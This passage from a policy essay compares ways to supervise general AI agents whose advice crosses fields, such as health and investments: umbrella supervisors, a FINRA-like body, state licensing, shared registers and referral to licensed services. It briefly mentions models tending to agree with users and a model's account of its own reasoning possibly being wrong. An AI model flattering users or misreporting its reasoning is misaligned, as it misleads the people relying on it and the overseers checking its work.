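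DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out the four regulators' current work on personal agents and how existing law applies to them. Their letter of 16 November to the Chancellor and three other ministers sets out what they expect of firms launching such agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A company can therefore brief one regulator about its agent without telling the others. Loosemore also criticises the government for publishing no position on agents that use public services for citizens, as the London worker's agent would if asked to claim unemployment benefit.

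Meta's launch of its Muse agent in the UK was an early test. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO told Meta about its duties before the launch, and Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The ICO could act early because data protection law covers any company that handles personal data, with or without a licence. The FCA published its own expectations for agents on the same day, but its licensing rules would bind Meta only if Muse carried on a regulated activity. The ICO is therefore well placed to notice that an agent used a medical fact in financial advice, but it has no standard for judging the diagnosis or the portfolio.

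*How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, a letter from the British technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT), asks 19 regulators, in sectors that include life sciences and law, to publish plans for AI and report on them every year. The letter reaches the fields the forum leaves out, but 19 separate plans may still leave nobody responsible for an error that starts in one field and causes harm in another.

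### An umbrella supervisor

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let a single American company own banks, brokers and insurers. Each business kept its own regulator, and the Federal Reserve became the umbrella supervisor of the parent company, which gave one agency a view of the whole group. To avoid duplicate work, Congress told the Fed to rely as far as possible on reports that other regulators already collected, and limited when it could examine a broker or insurer in the group directly.

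The 2008 crisis exposed problems with which companies had an umbrella supervisor and what that supervisor could see. State regulators supervised the insurance companies of American International Group (AIG). Because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the group as a whole. Huge losses came from a unit that was neither an insurer nor a savings bank and sold contracts that paid out if other companies' debts went bad. The government committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG.

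The SEC, not the Fed, supervised the five largest independent investment banks, through a programme they had joined voluntarily. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme in September 2008, saying recent months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work". Even with the Fed as umbrella supervisor of its parent company, Citigroup needed $45 billion of public capital. In 2010 Congress removed many of the limits on the Fed's examinations.

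Umbrella supervision of agents would need to be triggered by the number of users, not by the licences a company holds. Otherwise, buying a small adviser or an Arizona law firm could leave an AI company with a badly matched supervisor, like AIG's.

The supervisor would also need to read sessions itself, because the medical and securities regulators could both report accurately and still leave out that the diagnosis led to the portfolio. An AI company should be easier to supervise than AIG in this respect, because the operator holds the conversation in one place.

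A lead authority is a lighter version of the same idea. Under EU data protection law, a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the regulator where it has its main office, which for Meta is Ireland. Regulators elsewhere can object, and a European board settles the dispute. The Irish regulator had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the US, but in 2023 the board overruled it, and the regulator then fined Meta €1.2 billion. The board could settle that dispute because every regulator was applying the same law. A medical regulator and a securities regulator apply different laws, so a board above them would also need a rule for deciding which duty comes first.

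### A general AI regulator

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. In its legislative proposals of March 2026, the White House advised Congress to leave AI regulation to existing regulators rather than create a new rulemaking body.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, weighs the options for supervising the most advanced AI. A new agency would start without the habits of an old one, but it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Thomas also notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so calling a new regulator independent would no longer protect it from political control.

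A new regulator would have a great advantage in the Chicago case because Congress could make it responsible for the combined answer. The regulator could demand the whole session, see that a diagnosis had changed the investment advice, and order the operator to test for the same fault in other sessions. But it would have to ask a medical authority whether the diagnosis was wrong. Unless the law also took powers away from other regulators, the operator would face the new regulator in addition to all its existing ones.

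Few countries outside the US and China have chosen this route. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 25 single-sector instruments among 101. Four in five of the bodies enforcing them had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Since the single-sector instruments came from just ten jurisdictions, the survey doesn't show that the other ten have regulators ready to police agents' advice in each field.

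South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but neither the law nor its enforcement decree sets up a way to report serious incidents. Voluntary guidelines call for financial companies to report AI incidents to the financial supervisor through the system they already use. A hospital using the same model has no duty under the AI law to report such incidents.

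Borrowed reporting systems keep their original triggers, so an AI error that leaks no data, stops no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported to anyone. The Chicago mistake fits that description. The survey also found no rule requiring companies to collect related AI incidents and look for a common cause, as some financial rules on operational failures do. Of 127 prohibitions, 56% didn't specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, only about eight (14%) named a monitor other than the regulated company or body.

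### A self-regulatory body

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. FINRA is one, and the SEC approves its rules. Thomas notes that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

The idea spread quickly among AI companies and officials in 2026. Thomas proposed a version in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, then said that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with help from the industry. According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had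 helped develop the plan, under which the body would report to the SEC.

Part of the appeal was that the government had been improvising. Thomas recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

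Thomas would require membership of any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, though the supervising agency could change the threshold and add companies that tried to evade it. That starting point looks weaker after Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models fell below it, although a single model above the threshold would still make the whole company a member.

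AI companies might write rules to suit themselves. Thomas therefore wants independent members to outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Thomas also argues that member companies would want strict checks on their rivals. That incentive is less reliable when all their models share a fault, as may be the case with a tendency to agree with users.

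The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, also from July, argued that such choices would decide whether the regulator worked. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and high pay. But a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't usually let civil servants earn that much.

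The White House has not created the body. It circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported at the end of September that the president and six companies had instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

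On 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four goals of their still-nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The auditors haven't started work, but Cox's verdict on voluntary supervision of investment banks is a reason for caution.

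None of these plans would deal with the worker's complaint, because Thomas's body would write rules against catastrophic risks. FINRA does much more for ordinary customers. It examines whether brokers' recommendations suit the people who receive them, publishes brokers' disciplinary records and runs an arbitration service that brokers must use if a customer asks. A body for operators of general agents could copy those functions, but it would have to admit operators that rent their models. Thomas's proposal for licensed safety officers could also cover these operators, so that a named person would lose a licence for approving an agent without testing it on mixed sessions.

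### State licences and federal law

Any federal body would have to work with the states, which issue most professional licences in the US. In Illinois alone, one department licenses doctors, the Secretary of State's office regulates smaller investment advisers, and the state supreme court controls the legal profession. Congress can't constitutionally order state officials to run a federal programme, so a federal supervisor could ask them to share information about the session but not compel them to help.

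Congress can override state licensing, and has done so in a few narrow areas. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't stop a man who wasn't a lawyer from preparing patent applications there, because federal rules allowed him to represent clients before the Patent Office. A 1996 law divided investment advisers between the SEC and the states, and largely stopped states from licensing the firms that the SEC registers. Congress could likewise let federally approved agents explain contracts or symptoms in every state.

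Recent federal moves have targeted state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, exempting generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them, and the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers still stand.

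The White House's March 2026 proposals to Congress would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, but would let them enforce laws of general application. Diagnosing patients without a licence is unlawful with or without AI, so the Illinois Medical Practice Act would probably survive. The Illinois limits on how licensed therapists use AI would be more likely to be overridden, because they don't apply to therapists who work without it. Such an override would remove some AI-specific rules from the Chicago session but leave its main licensing problems.

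### Registers and shared records

Shared records could help under any of these arrangements. Suppose a faulty update causes one model to give bad advice to 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 complains. If half of the 100 complaints concern health, the medical licensing authorities in the 50 states will receive an average of one each. Each authority might treat its complaint as an isolated mistake. A shared database that recorded the model version would show all 100 complaints together.

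Registration would make those records possible. Each operator would register its agent under a number, which the agent would present whenever it contacted a broker, clinic or court. Thomas proposes a related register of open-weight models that have passed publicly funded tests. Companies that used a listed model would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards.

For the Chicago session, a shared entry might record that the agent answered a health question at 10:02, recommended investments at 10:09 with the health answer in its memory, sent an order to a named broker at 10:12 and drafted a legal letter at 10:20. Software can reliably log what information a model had when it wrote a reply. Establishing which information the model relied on is harder, because a model's own account of its reasoning may be wrong. An investigator would therefore use the entry to decide where to look,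 then read the full conversation for the details.

American share trading shows the problems such a system might have. After a sudden market crash in May 2010, the SEC adopted a rule in 2012 requiring exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order from the customer to the final trade. Brokers weren't fully reporting customer information until 2024. Critics objected to the expense and to the government holding so much personal data, and in 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names, addresses and years of birth. That database covers standard records from one industry, whereas a trail for agents would cover conversations and could reveal the worker's illness and bargaining plans to officials who needed only the trades.

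Operators could keep the conversations and put only the times, subjects, tools and version numbers in the shared register. A regulator would use the session number to request the part it needed, and would need a stronger reason to request a part that belonged to another field. According to the March paper, the ICO's rules already require traceable logs. The regulators would still need a law setting out who must search the register for patterns and what they must do when they find one.

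### Passing a step to a licensed service

An agent can also hand regulated steps to licensed services before anything goes wrong. When it recognises such a step, it stops, sends the relevant facts to the service and waits. For example, if an investment plan depends on a question about the user's rash, a doctor or an approved medical system answers the question and takes responsibility for the answer. The agent then uses that answer in the plan. The medical regulator supervises the service as usual, and the record shows who made each decision.

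This already works for trades, since an outside agent on Robinhood has to send its order through the licensed broker. The order is easy to pass on because it has only a few fixed facts, such as the fund, the amount and the price. Robinhood's customers have opened accounts for agents, which shows that the connection works and that people will use it, but not that the agents chose good investments.

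The other examples are narrow too. Garfield sends debt claims through a law firm, and Doctronic renews a fixed list of prescriptions under conditions that Utah set. Their customers have already chosen a service built for one job, whereas a general agent has to recognise the job first, which is less reliable. If an agent had used the stricter of Mohseni and Spanakis's detectors to refer conversations to lawyers, it would have missed 6% of the conversations that sought legal guidance, and a quarter of its referrals would have been unnecessary.

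Human review would also raise costs. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has five conversations about health each month, one in ten of those conversations needs a doctor, and the doctor charges $40. The reviews would cost an average of $20 a month, as much as the subscription itself. The operator would then have a reason to set its detector to refer fewer cases to doctors. Automated licensed services would cost less, if states allowed them.

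The licensed service can judge only the facts it receives. If the agent asked the doctor whether the medicine can cause a rash but left out a second drug, the doctor might answer that question correctly but miss a risk from the combination. The agent must also delay any steps that depend on the answer. If shares return 7% a year, waiting two days for the doctor before investing the $60,000 would cost the worker about $23 in expected gains, far less than the $5,400 loss. An operator could build that pause into its software, and a regulator could test it by running a session in which the doctor's reply changes the size of the investment.
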